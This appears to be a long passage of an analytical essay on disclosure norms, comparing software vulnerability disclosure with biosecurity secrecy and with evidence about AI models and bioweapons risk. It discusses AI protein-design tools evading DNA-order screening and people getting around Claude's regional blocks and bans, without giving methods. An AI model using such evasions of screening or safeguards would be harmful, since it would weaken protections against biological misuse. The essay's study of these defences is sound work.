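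Delay has some value even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, because economists discount future costs. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that disclosure is worthwhile only if attackers finding the flaw first would be at least about 12% worse. He warned that the database was in bad shape, and limited his conclusion to routine flaws of known types. He also left out the possibility that embarrassment leads vendors to write better software, for which he knew of no good evidence.

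Ozment (2005) replied with cleaner data on one operating system, OpenBSD. People did report flaws in its old code less often over time, though a later correction showed a slower decline than he had first thought. He also showed that different researchers do find the same flaws. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), a Harvard paper, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects internet traffic, which went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

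Estimates of the rediscovery rate vary widely. The Harvard researchers found that other people rediscovered 15% to 20% of 4,300 flaws within a year, as Pindrop reported. The RAND Corporation's estimate, quoted by Flashpoint, was about 5.7% a year for a set of flaws unknown to the public. Rescorla's formula shows how much this difference matters. The table assumes that the rate stays constant and that attackers make all the rediscoveries, and it ignores discounting.

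| Rediscovery rate | Secret attacks must cost more than this multiple of public ones, over 1 year | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 16.5 | 1.25 |
| 15% a year | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 20% a year | 4 | 0.12 |

Over one year, disclosure is hard to justify at any of these rates. Over ten, it looks reasonable at the Harvard rates and doubtful at RAND's. AI has probably raised the rate, which strengthens the case for disclosure. But AI also turns patches into attacks so quickly that it may have increased the harm from public attacks, which weakens the case. Nobody has comparable figures for dangerous biological findings, so people who say that a discovery was bound to come out anyway are guessing at the rate their argument depends on.

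### Kaufman's reply

In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (August 2023), Kaufman argues that openness has done computer security a great deal of good but would be dangerous in biology, because the fields differ in what can be done after someone discovers a weakness. A software company can repair its product, programmers can avoid repeating the mistake, and users usually have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves. In biology, there is no vendor to make the repair, a specific fix can take years, a general one may be impossible, and protecting people in the meantime could be enormously expensive.

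Kaufman asked readers to imagine a world in which computer security had never developed. Cars and surgical robots run on insecure old software, the original programmers have moved on, and disaster has been avoided only because the people capable of causing it have better things to do. He wrote that bringing in researchers who publish every flaw they find "would not go well". Schneier could reply that such a world should start repairing its software, and that it won't until someone shows how bad things are. Kaufman's answer is that the flaws would be public years before they were fixed.

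The differences he points out also affect Rescorla's formula. The damage from public attacks on software falls as people install patches. If no patch exists, the damage keeps growing, so disclosure makes sense only if attackers are almost certain to find the weakness themselves. The finding that attacks end sooner under full disclosure is also not very reassuring, because that happened when defenders had countermeasures to install.

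Without a vendor, biology also lacks the pressure that makes coordinated disclosure work. The threat of publication pushes Microsoft to fix a flaw in Windows. The same threat would frighten governments and vaccine makers if it concerned a weakness in the human immune system, but none of them could fix the weakness within a 90-day deadline.

Readers had raised similar objections in comments on Schneier's 2011 post about H5N1. One wrote that he couldn't patch his immune system, and others replied that vaccination does that. A later comment compared vaccines to updates for antivirus software, which recognises particular threats. A patch, by contrast, removes the weakness itself, so it protects against every attack that relies on it. Biology has reasonable equivalents of antivirus updates but almost nothing equivalent to a patch.

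Kaufman had worked in biosecurity for only about a year when he wrote the essay, and he didn't try to measure the harm from either culture. He also regretted that caution slowed people down and made it harder to set priorities, because they couldn't all discuss what worried them most. His argument is strongest for pathogens and the human body, and much weaker for AI models and the parts of biosecurity that run on software, such as the systems DNA suppliers use to check orders.

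### Weaknesses in biology and tests of AI models

People who compare AI warnings with software flaws often confuse disclosing a biological weakness, such as a change that would let a virus escape a vaccine, with disclosing how someone tested an AI model, including details such as sample sizes and scoring formulas. Kaufman's objections apply fully to the biological weakness but hardly to the description of the test, because it contains nothing for a vendor to patch.

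Cryptographers publish a method and keep the key secret. This practice is a better guide to handling tests of AI models than to handling pathogens. A developer can publish a test's design, keep the hazardous questions secret, and write new ones if they leak. Publishing the design would let critics find errors in it, although they would still need a trusted reviewer to check whether the questions were any good.

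A way around a chatbot's safeguards may be dangerous to publish, but there is a developer to report it to. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can often change it within days, so it makes sense to report the flaw privately first and publish it later. This works less well for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can't force them to update their copies. Even after a repair, a researcher might describe the failure without printing the hazardous answer.

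In April 2026, the scientists who gave chatbot transcripts to The New York Times were in much the same position as software researchers who had announced flaws without details. The AI companies answered that the transcripts weren't detailed enough to cause harm, much as software vendors had once dismissed flaws as theoretical. Software researchers could respond by publishing everything, but a biologist who thinks the details could help kill people can't responsibly do that, so a company can dismiss the warning at less risk to itself. The biologist could show the evidence to a reviewer both sides trust, but that puts pressure on the company only if the reviewer can publish a verdict.

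### The Paraphrase Project

The closest biological equivalent of coordinated disclosure began at Microsoft in late 2023. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' order-screening software did not reliably recognise them. Horvitz (2025) explained in *When AI Meets Biology* that the team copied how security researchers treat a "zero-day", a flaw that has no patch yet.

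For about ten months, the team worked in confidence with DNA synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They repeatedly tested and improved the screening systems, then sent a fix to synthesis companies around the world. The team waited until companies had widely adopted the fix before publishing in *Science* on 2 October 2025. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes both the weakness and the fix.

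The warning could be specific because someone could fix the problem. The team knew which software had failed and which companies used it, and those companies were few enough to approach privately. The repair was a software change, so it took months, whereas a vaccine might take years. By October 2025, many suppliers had already reduced the weakness that an attacker would learn about from the paper. In Swire's terms, helping the defenders first moved the disclosure towards the open-source case.

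Unlike Project Zero, which publishes on a set date regardless, Horvitz's team waited until the fix was in place. A 90-day limit would have exposed the weakness about seven months before the confidential work ended. Waiting was easier to justify because the companies were cooperating, and Horvitz mentions no threat to publish. The case therefore counts somewhat against Schneier's view that coordinated disclosure needs such a threat, though a company that sells DNA has an obvious interest in not supplying a weapon. If the companies had ignored the report, the team would have faced a much harder choice.

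Wittmann and colleagues reported that the repair greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to work, but it did not catch all of them. It also can't help when a supplier doesn't screen its orders. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* makes clear that the original finding came from computer simulations. The redesigned proteins kept their predicted structure and might have kept their function, but the simulations could not establish that they would have been toxic.

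The team still had to decide what other scientists could see. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. The team chose tiered access, in which the amount of detail readers get depends on who they are and why they ask. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

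Researchers who want the restricted material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements with confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running. Horvitz believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such an approach to an information hazard.

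In 2012 the experts the WHO gathered in Geneva rejected redaction of the H5N1 papers, partly because no system existed for giving the withheld details to approved users. The Microsoft team had an easier task. It could build a system for one set of data while the paper was still confidential, and it didn't have to supply flu laboratories and health agencies worldwide at short notice. Schneier's warning about networked computers still applies to whatever IBBIS holds and to every approved user's copy.

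Tiered access also makes the published claims easier to check, but only for some people. A university biologist who doubts the detection results can apply for the data and try to reproduce the results. A journalist or an independent sceptic may lack a relevant affiliation or research project, and would then have to rely on someone the committee has approved. Even an approved critic who found a mistake might be unable to publish the evidence without breaking the confidentiality agreement.

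## How secrecy hampers the correction of mistakes among biosecurity researchers

Secrecy also makes it harder for the people trusted with the details to discover their own mistakes. Researchers usually learn they are wrong when someone reads their work and objects. If a threat model exists only in private documents and conversations, few people can object to it, and those few are likely to be colleagues who think alike. AI developers rely on biosecurity specialists to help design and grade their tests, so a specialist's mistake about which step in building a weapon is hardest can also distort the evidence about AI.

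The damage can build up. A senior researcher decides that a certain kind of attack is feasible but doesn't publish the reasons. Junior colleagues can't check the reasoning, so they accept the conclusion and work on the defences it suggests. Those defences become the safe things to talk about, and other ideas get less attention. After a few years many people hold the same view, and outsiders may suppose that each of those people reached it independently.

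### Five estimates from one source

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic in the next 30 years at 3%, 4%, 4%, 4% and 5%. All five have read the same confidential assessment, which says one attempt in ten would get past a certain technical obstacle. The true figure is one in a hundred. If the experts' estimates are proportional to the figure they read, each is ten times higher than it would have been with the true one, and their average is 4% instead of 0.4%. Averaging tends to cancel errors that differ between experts, but not an error they all share.

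A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that n overlapping ones are worth:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors. If it is zero, five opinions count as five independent opinions. If it is 0.5, they count as 1.7, and if it is 0.9, they count as 1.1. Outsiders can't judge the correlation unless they know where the experts got their information. If the experts all relied on one unpublished assessment, they could help by disclosing that, which would tell an attacker very little.

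Real estimates are also close together. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, cites a 2008 conference at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the median estimate of the risk from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%. The paper also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 3% for an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or something comparably permanent. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, told Wiblin in a 2025 podcast interview that the chance of a biological catastrophe threatening human survival was 1% to 3%. Ord and Snyder-Beattie had both worked at the institute that held the conference, which makes the agreement between the three figures less impressive, though it doesn't show that they rest on one source.

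### Testimony from inside the field

The most direct account of these problems is a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the website of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In it, a biosecurity researcher described junior people in the movement deferring to senior ones without fully understanding their reasons. According to the post, Open Philanthropy in effect controlled all the movement's efforts to bring newcomers into biosecurity. Its staff were particularly cautious about information hazards and too busy for many individual conversations, so newcomers had little chance to learn their reasoning, let alone criticise it.

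One researcher quoted in the post complained of a "gospel" of approved ideas, and of too often hearing the question "are you going to do PPE or UVC?" PPE is personal protective equipment, such as masks, and UVC is ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs. The researcher thought even some experienced people were reluctant to look beyond this short list.

Such a list can influence what researchers work on even if nobody enforces it. A commenter on the post chose to work on ultraviolet light partly because it involved few secrets, but suspected that more sensitive work might have done more good. The commenter added that secret work can hold back a young researcher's career because it leaves little to show for the effort.

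80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by a careers-advice organisation, contains similar accounts from more senior people. One of the 11 experts had found it "surprisingly difficult even to define the problem", because colleagues wouldn't say what it was. Another said that a few people had used concerns about information hazards to gain a lot of power. When this expert knew enough to judge those people's work, the expert found their error rate too high to justify the trust placed in them. The expert also suspected "severe mistakes" in their threat models, but couldn't identify them.

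A third expert described how secrecy may weaken the screening of DNA orders. Suppliers have to decide which orders are dangerous, but the expert said that the American government gives them only some of the sequences it considers harmful. Suppliers might therefore miss a dangerous order that the government would have recognised.

All this is testimony, and nobody has measured how often secret threat models are wrong or whether open ones are better. People who feel excluded may also overestimate the value of what they haven't seen. But the criticism in the 2023 post is somewhat more credible because Open Philanthropy was paying for the writer's research, which gave the writer a reason to be polite about the organization. The experts also disagreed with one another. One wanted public disclosure only when absolutely necessary, for fear of inspiring attackers, and another was irritated by colleagues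 who found a frightening paper and then published an explanation of how to misuse it.

The complaint about a single funder also applies to only part of biosecurity. *Biosecurity*, a review by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), put US federal spending on the field at nearly $6 billion in 2012. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* pointed to other private donors. Open Philanthropy had the most influence among people in the movement who worked on the worst catastrophes. Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on these full-time, so a handful of senior people could shape what most of them believed.

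### What else secrecy can prevent

In their essay on information hazards in biology, Crawford and colleagues list several ways secrecy can cause harm. Scientists may fail to develop countermeasures because they don't know about a threat. Talented people may avoid a field that looks empty. Workers who see only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous. In one invented example, researchers don't disclose how dangerous a virus is because they want to avoid inspiring a weapon, so other laboratories go on handling it with inadequate precautions.

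Crawford and colleagues' most useful real example comes from the early 1970s, when a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg told people outside the laboratory about a plan to move bacterial DNA into mammalian cells using a virus that causes tumours in animals. The biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and warned Berg that it might be dangerous. According to Crawford and colleagues, Berg's group had not fully thought through the danger until then.

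This is good evidence that a group of experts can overlook a risk an outsider notices quickly. It is weaker evidence for publishing everything, because the student had told only some other scientists. Showing a threat model to a few competent strangers might provide much of the benefit of publishing it.

### Examples that pass from text to text

Thorstad failed to get details of the feared risks from biosecurity specialists, and looked instead at the public examples that effective altruists use. Thorstad argues that writers copy these examples from one another without checking them, and that some don't support the writers' point once you add the missing context.

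One example concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Several writers point out that its support unit had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. Ord suggested raising the budget from $1.4 million to $80 million and giving the unit power to investigate suspected violations. Thorstad replies that the main obstacle is politics. Governments spent the 1990s trying to strengthen the treaty, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft agreement. Pharmaceutical companies feared that inspectors would expose trade secrets, and smaller countries feared that inspections would become a pretext for sanctions or war. Readers who hear only about the budget will think the problem is much easier to solve than it is.

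The other example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack. Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett wrote that the cult sought biological weapons "for the express purpose of causing extinction". Thorstad cites a book on the cult by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who found that its leader expected his followers to survive and rebuild civilisation. A group that wants to survive its own attack needs protection that nobody else has, which makes its task much harder. The correction weakens the claim that terrorists have tried to cause human extinction, but Aum is still a good example of a group that wanted to kill enormous numbers of people.

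Secrecy caused neither mistake. The treaty's history and Lifton's book are both public, and several writers still got them wrong. But because the sources are public, Thorstad could look up the facts and correct the mistakes. Secrecy may also make writers rely more on stock examples, since they can't publish the ones that worry them most.

The story of al-Zawahiri and anthrax has changed in a similar way. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, tells it as a warning about open publication. The paper says that he began the programme in 2001, guided entirely by published science. He actually started it in 1999, after noticing his enemies' warnings. The paper also reports that al-Qaeda began growing anthrax bacteria, but leaves out Leitenberg's point that it never had a harmful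 strain. This version makes scientific journals look more dangerous and public alarm look less dangerous.

Errors are easier to find when the reasoning is published. Bakerlee and Alexanian confused percentages with percentage points, and any reader can spot the mistake because they printed their figures. The same mistake in a confidential memo might have influenced decisions for years.

### A $40 billion purchase

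The 2023 post illustrates how secrecy affects spending with the example of powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood. At $500 each, which the post treats as a low price, respirators for 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population, would cost $40 billion before storage and management. They last about five years, so maintaining the stock would cost roughly $8 billion a year.

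A finance minister asked to fund a stockpile of protective equipment would want to know why cheaper masks wouldn't do and how likely the disaster was. The stockpile seems worth its cost only if a pandemic could be far worse than any on record and ordinary equipment would fail. To argue this, advocates would have to describe the new threats in detail, which many of them think they should not do. The minister would have to take their word for it or refuse the money.

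A commenter replied that advocates could justify almost all such policies without mentioning engineered weapons, because natural pandemics were reason enough to stockpile basic equipment and the risk of laboratory accidents could justify developing much better equipment. The commenter thought that discussing engineered weapons would add little, since policymakers paid little attention to the difference between a large disaster and an enormous one. This may be true of many politicians, but it concerns only how to persuade them. Justifying a purchase that makes sense only for an enormous disaster still requires evidence that such a disaster is plausible.

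### Do broad defences need a threat model?

Snyder-Beattie later made a stronger case for defences that don't depend on a particular threat. In his October 2025 essay *The Four Pillars*, he argues that any list of dangerous pathogens would be incomplete and that a determined attacker could choose something not on it. But every pathogen has to enter the body to infect someone, and he considers the lungs the hardest route to protect. Good masks and clean indoor air should therefore help even against threats nobody has thought of.

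Snyder-Beattie recommends reusable rubber masks (elastomeric respirators), which cost less than $50, last more than ten years in storage and typically filter out 99% of particles. In the Wiblin interview, he said he hoped to reduce the price to $10 and gave a storage life of 20 years. The table compares the cost of covering the same 80 million people, assuming for illustration that any of these stockpiles would prevent $50 trillion of losses in a catastrophe. The last column shows how likely a catastrophe must be each year for the purchase to pay for itself.

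| Equipment | Purchase | Cost per year of storage life | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered respirators at $500, lasting 5 years | $40 billion | $8 billion | 1 in 6,250 |
| Reusable masks at $50, lasting 10 years | $4 billion | $400 million | 1 in 125,000 |
| Reusable masks at $10, lasting 20 years | $800 million | $40 million | 1 in 1.25 million |

Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year would buy any of these, while someone who puts it at 1 in 50,000 would buy the reusable masks but not the powered respirators. An expensive stockpile is worthwhile only if the more worried person is right, but people with very different threat models can agree to buy equipment that is cheap enough, so they have less need to see one another's evidence.

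The table is also based on the assumption that all the equipment works equally well, but whether it does depends on the threat. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear masks that remove 99% of particles, only about one particle in 10,000 gets through both. Snyder-Beattie thinks this might stop even the worst infections that pass between people. He is less confident about "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. These could persist in soil or dust. With no infected person to wear a second mask, the protection would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. For that case he suggests better masks, or adding powered airflow to the ordinary ones, which would cost more.

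The argument for broad defences is therefore convincing about what type of equipment to build, but it can't settle how strong the protection should be or how much to spend on it. Even the number of people to cover is uncertain, since the studies Snyder-Beattie cites suggest that between 12 million and 45 million Americans would need protection to keep essential services running. Readers can follow his reasoning about mirror bacteria because scientists have discussed them publicly, but they couldn't follow a case for better masks that depended on a threat he kept secret.

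### Other reasons for silence

Some commenters on the 2023 post questioned whether information hazards were the main problem. The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, another funding organisation, agreed that the field was opaque but pointed to more ordinary causes: writing things up takes time, and openness can damage relations with future donors or cause bad publicity. The grants head thought these obstacles were easier to overcome than information hazards, and that researchers could openly debate many safe questions, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons.

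Gregory Lewis, lead author of the paper on information hazards in biotechnology, had made a similar point in reply to Crawford and colleagues. He wrote that people in biosecurity are often discreet for other reasons, because the field involves powerful institutions and politically sensitive subjects, and a clumsy newcomer can discredit a good idea. One of the essay's authors answered that many people who raised concerns about information hazards understood that concept better than they understood biology.

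If Lewis is right, better rules about hazardous information would solve only part of the problem. A threat model may stay private because its author is busy or wants to protect a relationship with a minister. It then gets no more criticism than one that is too dangerous to publish, even though its author could show it to many more people.

### Evidence from other secret fields

The evidence from other secret fields is mostly anecdotal. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie described the Soviet biological weapons programme as concentric circles, in which most scientists at a large plague institute believed they were helping to prevent the disease while an inner group used their results to make weapons. People who don't know a project's purpose can't object to it. Snyder-Beattie added that weapons programmes tend to develop their own interests and pursue ever nastier weapons with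 little strategic use. Secrecy probably contributed to this, but so did money, since the Soviet programme may have received up to 1% of the country's defence budget.

American intelligence on Iraq is closer to the example of the five experts. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States told the United Nations that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. As Thorstad notes, the invaders found no serious evidence of an active programme. An American presidential commission later found that nearly all the intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories had come from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Several agencies had endorsed a claim that depended on him. Intelligence agencies can't publish their informants' names, but analysts could have told policymakers more clearly how much depended on one person. The case shows that many experts can review a claim and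 still all depend on the same source, though a single failure can't show how often secrecy leads to error.

### Changes since 2025

Some of these habits have begun to change. Snyder-Beattie published his strategy, prices and assumptions in his essay, where anyone could criticise them. Publication has already led to at least one correction. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that the masks in America's national stockpile had been unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic because they had expired. The transcript now includes his correction that the main problem was having too few. The difference matters to anyone planning a stockpile, because longer-lasting masks solve only the expiry problem.

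In a later essay, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie attributed more than 95% of the worst biological risk to attacks on people, less than 5% to attacks on agriculture and less than 1% to attacks on the environment. He also wrote that he used to think surviving something like mirror bacteria might require equipment resembling spacesuits and airlocks, but further calculations persuaded him that existing respirators and air filters could protect a household. Outsiders might have corrected this assumption sooner if they had seen it. He still withheld some examples of how attackers could defeat specific medical defences, but readers can now dispute much of the argument without them. One commenter welcomed the funder's new openness and said the community now had "better common knowledge".

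RAND's framework, also from October 2025, replaces informal judgements about disclosure with written ones. Atanda and colleagues ask researchers to complete a form that takes under 30 minutes before a project begins, and a longer one within eight weeks of the start and no later than the midpoint. The researchers repeat both at the end, in case the project has produced an unexpected hazard. They rate the likelihood and consequences of misuse on five-point scales, and an independent group can review their answers. Later reviewers therefore have some written reasoning to examine, which they wouldn't have if a senior colleague had only given advice in private. But the forms mainly help people decide whether to release a finding, and a reviewer could approve secrecy without checking whether the finding is correct.

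Greater openness hasn't yet made the field's ideas much more varied. Masks and ultraviolet light, the two favourites the researcher complained about in 2023, both appear in Snyder-Beattie's strategy, though they may simply be good ideas. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, which argues for a new training programme, describes its reasoning as a synthesis of recent work, particularly by Coefficient Giving's team. Newcomers now have written arguments they can challenge, but many of those arguments still come from one funder.

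## Why outsiders discount claims they cannot check

Junior biosecurity researchers can ask senior colleagues what worries them, but people outside the field usually have only the warning and must decide how far to believe it without seeing the evidence. Many give it little weight. Simple arithmetic can lead a listener to do so even if they think the people who issued the warning are perfectly honest, though those people may take the doubt as stubbornness or an accusation of lying.

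### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a threat is real. The listener also thinks the speakers would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't.

If 100 of 1,000 possible threats are real, and speakers warn about 90 of those and 540 of the other 900, then 90 of their 630 warnings are correct. Hearing a warning should therefore raise a listener's belief that the threat is real from 10% to about 14%.

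Now suppose the speakers include details that others can check. They then give fewer false warnings, because they know critics would expose many of them. If the rate of false warnings falls from 60% to 10%, the speakers warn about 90 real threats and 90 false ones, and a warning raises the listener's belief that the threat is real to 50%.

In general:

P(real | warning) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

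Here p is the listener's belief before the warning, a is the chance of a warning if the threat is real, and b is the chance of one if it isn't. The table keeps a at 90% and shows the results for listeners with different starting beliefs.

| Belief beforehand | After a vague warning (b = 60%) | After a checkable warning (b = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

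A vague warning leaves all three roughly where they started, so people who disagreed before it will go on disagreeing.

Honest people can have a 60% rate of false warnings. Someone who thinks that missing a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm should warn whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 5%, and many of those warnings will be wrong. Anthropic told Volz that it had erred on the side of caution in the five biology cases it published in September 2026, because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences. A reader can agree with that policy and still discount the warnings it produces.

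If a careful speaker would withhold details whether or not the threat was real, their absence doesn't count against the claim, and the listener stays at 14%. But a speaker with good evidence would normally want to include harmless details, such as the number of people in a study. If those are missing, the listener might raise the estimated rate of false warnings, and if that rate reached 90%, a warning would carry no information.

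Nobody knows these rates, and two reasonable listeners may guess very differently. Details help only if somebody is able and willing to check them. A vivid account that nobody checks may persuade people without being any more reliable.

### Thorstad's requests for details

The philosopher David Thorstad, who corrected the stock examples about Aum Shinrikyo and the weapons treaty, asked senior effective altruists, including some who work in biosecurity, exactly what catastrophe they feared. They replied that the details would be an information hazard. Thorstad suggested asking a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, to evaluate their concerns independently, but they refused. One of them said they understood why Thorstad couldn't believe people who wouldn't argue for their views in detail, and was prepared to accept his disbelief.

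The first refusal shouldn't have changed Thorstad's mind much in either direction. Thorstad publishes criticism of the field, and a cautious person with a real secret wouldn't share it with someone who might print it. The second refusal is harder to explain, because the CIA already keeps secrets about weapons. Still, an official might leak the idea, or a government that learned of a new weapon might decide to study it. The agency might also keep its verdict secret, in which case sceptics would learn nothing. But if a threat is too sensitive to show any outside reviewer, only people who already believe in it can assess it.

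Thorstad named none of these people, so readers can't ask for their side of the story. The one who accepted being disbelieved is at least consistent. Someone who needs money only from funders who already agree can leave sceptics unconvinced, but that becomes a problem when the same person wants a government to spend billions on respirators.

Lacking evidence for a high estimate is also different from having evidence for a low one. Thorstad has argued that experts widely consider the chance of an existential biological catastrophe this century to be quite low. A critic replied that the support for this came from only a few groups of researchers. Another reader doubted that secrecy was the real source of disagreement. The reader suggested that both sides may think a catastrophe is unlikely in the near term but differ over how much weight to give a small chance of enormous harm. If so, seeing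 the secret details would not bring them much closer to agreement.

### Objections that AI researchers rarely addressed

Matsakis (2023) interviewed biosecurity specialists for *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, a sceptical article published by the news site Semafor in November 2023. The specialists thought people were underestimating how hard it is to make a biological weapon. An attacker with a promising design would still have to produce it, test it and find a way to spread it. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that nobody can predict how a new pathogen will behave in people, since virologists still can't do this reliably for new strains of COVID-19.

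Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University had interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. She stressed "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people acquire by working in a laboratory. She said each stage of a weapons project needs different specialists with this skill. Matsakis found that AI researchers who warned about biological weapons "rarely mentioned" any of these arguments.

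People who warn about AI and biological weapons could have answered most of the well-known objections without helping an attacker. For example, saying whether a test covered practical laboratory work or only written answers reveals nothing dangerous. A listener who hears no reply may conclude that the speakers haven't considered the objections, and raise their estimate of how often such warnings are false.

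The best reply in the article came from Rocco Casagrande, whose company, Gryphon Scientific, had spent more than 150 hours testing Claude for Anthropic. He told Matsakis that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. An expert who is surprised by a result is more persuasive than one who expected it. But readers couldn't learn what had surprised him, because Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings. That December, Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a Senate forum that the company's work with AI developers had included controlled experiments.

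Researchers kept raising similar objections. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the published studies, called them "often speculative" or limited in method and transparency, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, said that developers' tests arguably still missed important physical obstacles, and that answering the sceptics would probably require trials in which people do laboratory work.

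The evidence since then favours neither side completely. Models score highly on virology troubleshooting, which suggests that they have some of the practical knowledge Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had in mind, but they did not significantly help the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. The sceptics' view was useful because it could be tested, and the trial did so without a dangerous pathogen.

### Press reactions to the September 2026 report

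Some people disbelieved Anthropic's five cases, and others believed them too readily. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quoted an X user who wrote that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeated it uncritically. Combs did not name the user or suggest that the user had any expertise. The first complaint was fair as applied to the public, which could not verify the cases because Anthropic had published neither the conversations nor the names of the laboratories.

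The second complaint is true of some of the coverage. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described the cases as models "being used to develop biological weapons", much as the Washington Examiner did. Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors plotting virus* (2026) announced a threat in its headline, but explained in the article that Anthropic wasn't claiming the researchers intended to make weapons.

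*Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, by McPhillips for CNN, reported that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", but Anthropic had called most of them ordinary civilian science. The article's passage on biology also quoted Anthropic's statement that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, which comes from Anthropic's chapter on hacking. In the biology chapter, all the people Anthropic describes as implicated are working scientists.

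Some coverage made Anthropic's defences look better than they were. Combs reported the company's claim that it had disrupted every operation in the report. But Anthropic also disclosed that the people running the platform in the chikungunya case regained access within days of being banned. In the last three cases, its filters had done little or nothing to hinder the work. Readers who saw only the headlines could have ended up too frightened of the scientists and too confident in the safeguards. They could have corrected both mistakes by reading the public document, so better disclosure alone would not have prevented them.

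Withheld details also left room for guesses. Anthropic named no countries, but Common Dreams quoted an NBC report that the company excludes only a few regions, including China, Iran and Russia. A reader who already distrusted one of those governments could easily assume it was one of the unnamed countries. Vague warnings may therefore persuade people most when they match an existing suspicion, and that match is a poor guide to whether a warning is true.

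### What experts would need to see

Gregory Koblentz gave the most useful response. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it is not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research in Anthropic's cases had to a state weapons programme. His caution carries some weight because he is willing to call research too risky, and had earlier criticised the case for making horsepox.

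Koblentz said he would want to examine the researchers' publications and interests, their institution and its affiliations, their funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. He didn't consider military involvement suspicious by itself, since the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

Little of this information would teach anyone to make a weapon. Most of it would identify the scientists, whom Anthropic said it wanted to protect, so the company could show it to a reviewer in confidence with little information hazard. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities, some of whom could presumably make the checks Koblentz described, but its report doesn't include their conclusions.

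Koblentz also thought the scientists might have tried to hide their locations either to keep a weapons project secret or simply to get the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around geographical blocks. Because Anthropic doesn't serve those countries, any scientist there who wants to use Claude has to evade its controls, whatever the research is for. The evasion is therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme, just as a warning is weak evidence of danger when speakers would give it whether or not the danger was real.

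Two outsiders who reviewed the report before publication were much more alarmed, and both went further than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber called the scientists state-sponsored weapons developers. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, told Volz that the findings were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build harmful pathogens.

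Volz said they had reviewed the report, but did not mention whether they had seen the conversations or been told the scientists' names. If they saw only the report, they had roughly the same evidence as Koblentz, and their stronger conclusions probably came from what they already believed. Weber, who once oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea were still developing banned biological weapons. He may know classified facts that make his reading more likely to be right, but outsiders can't check those either.

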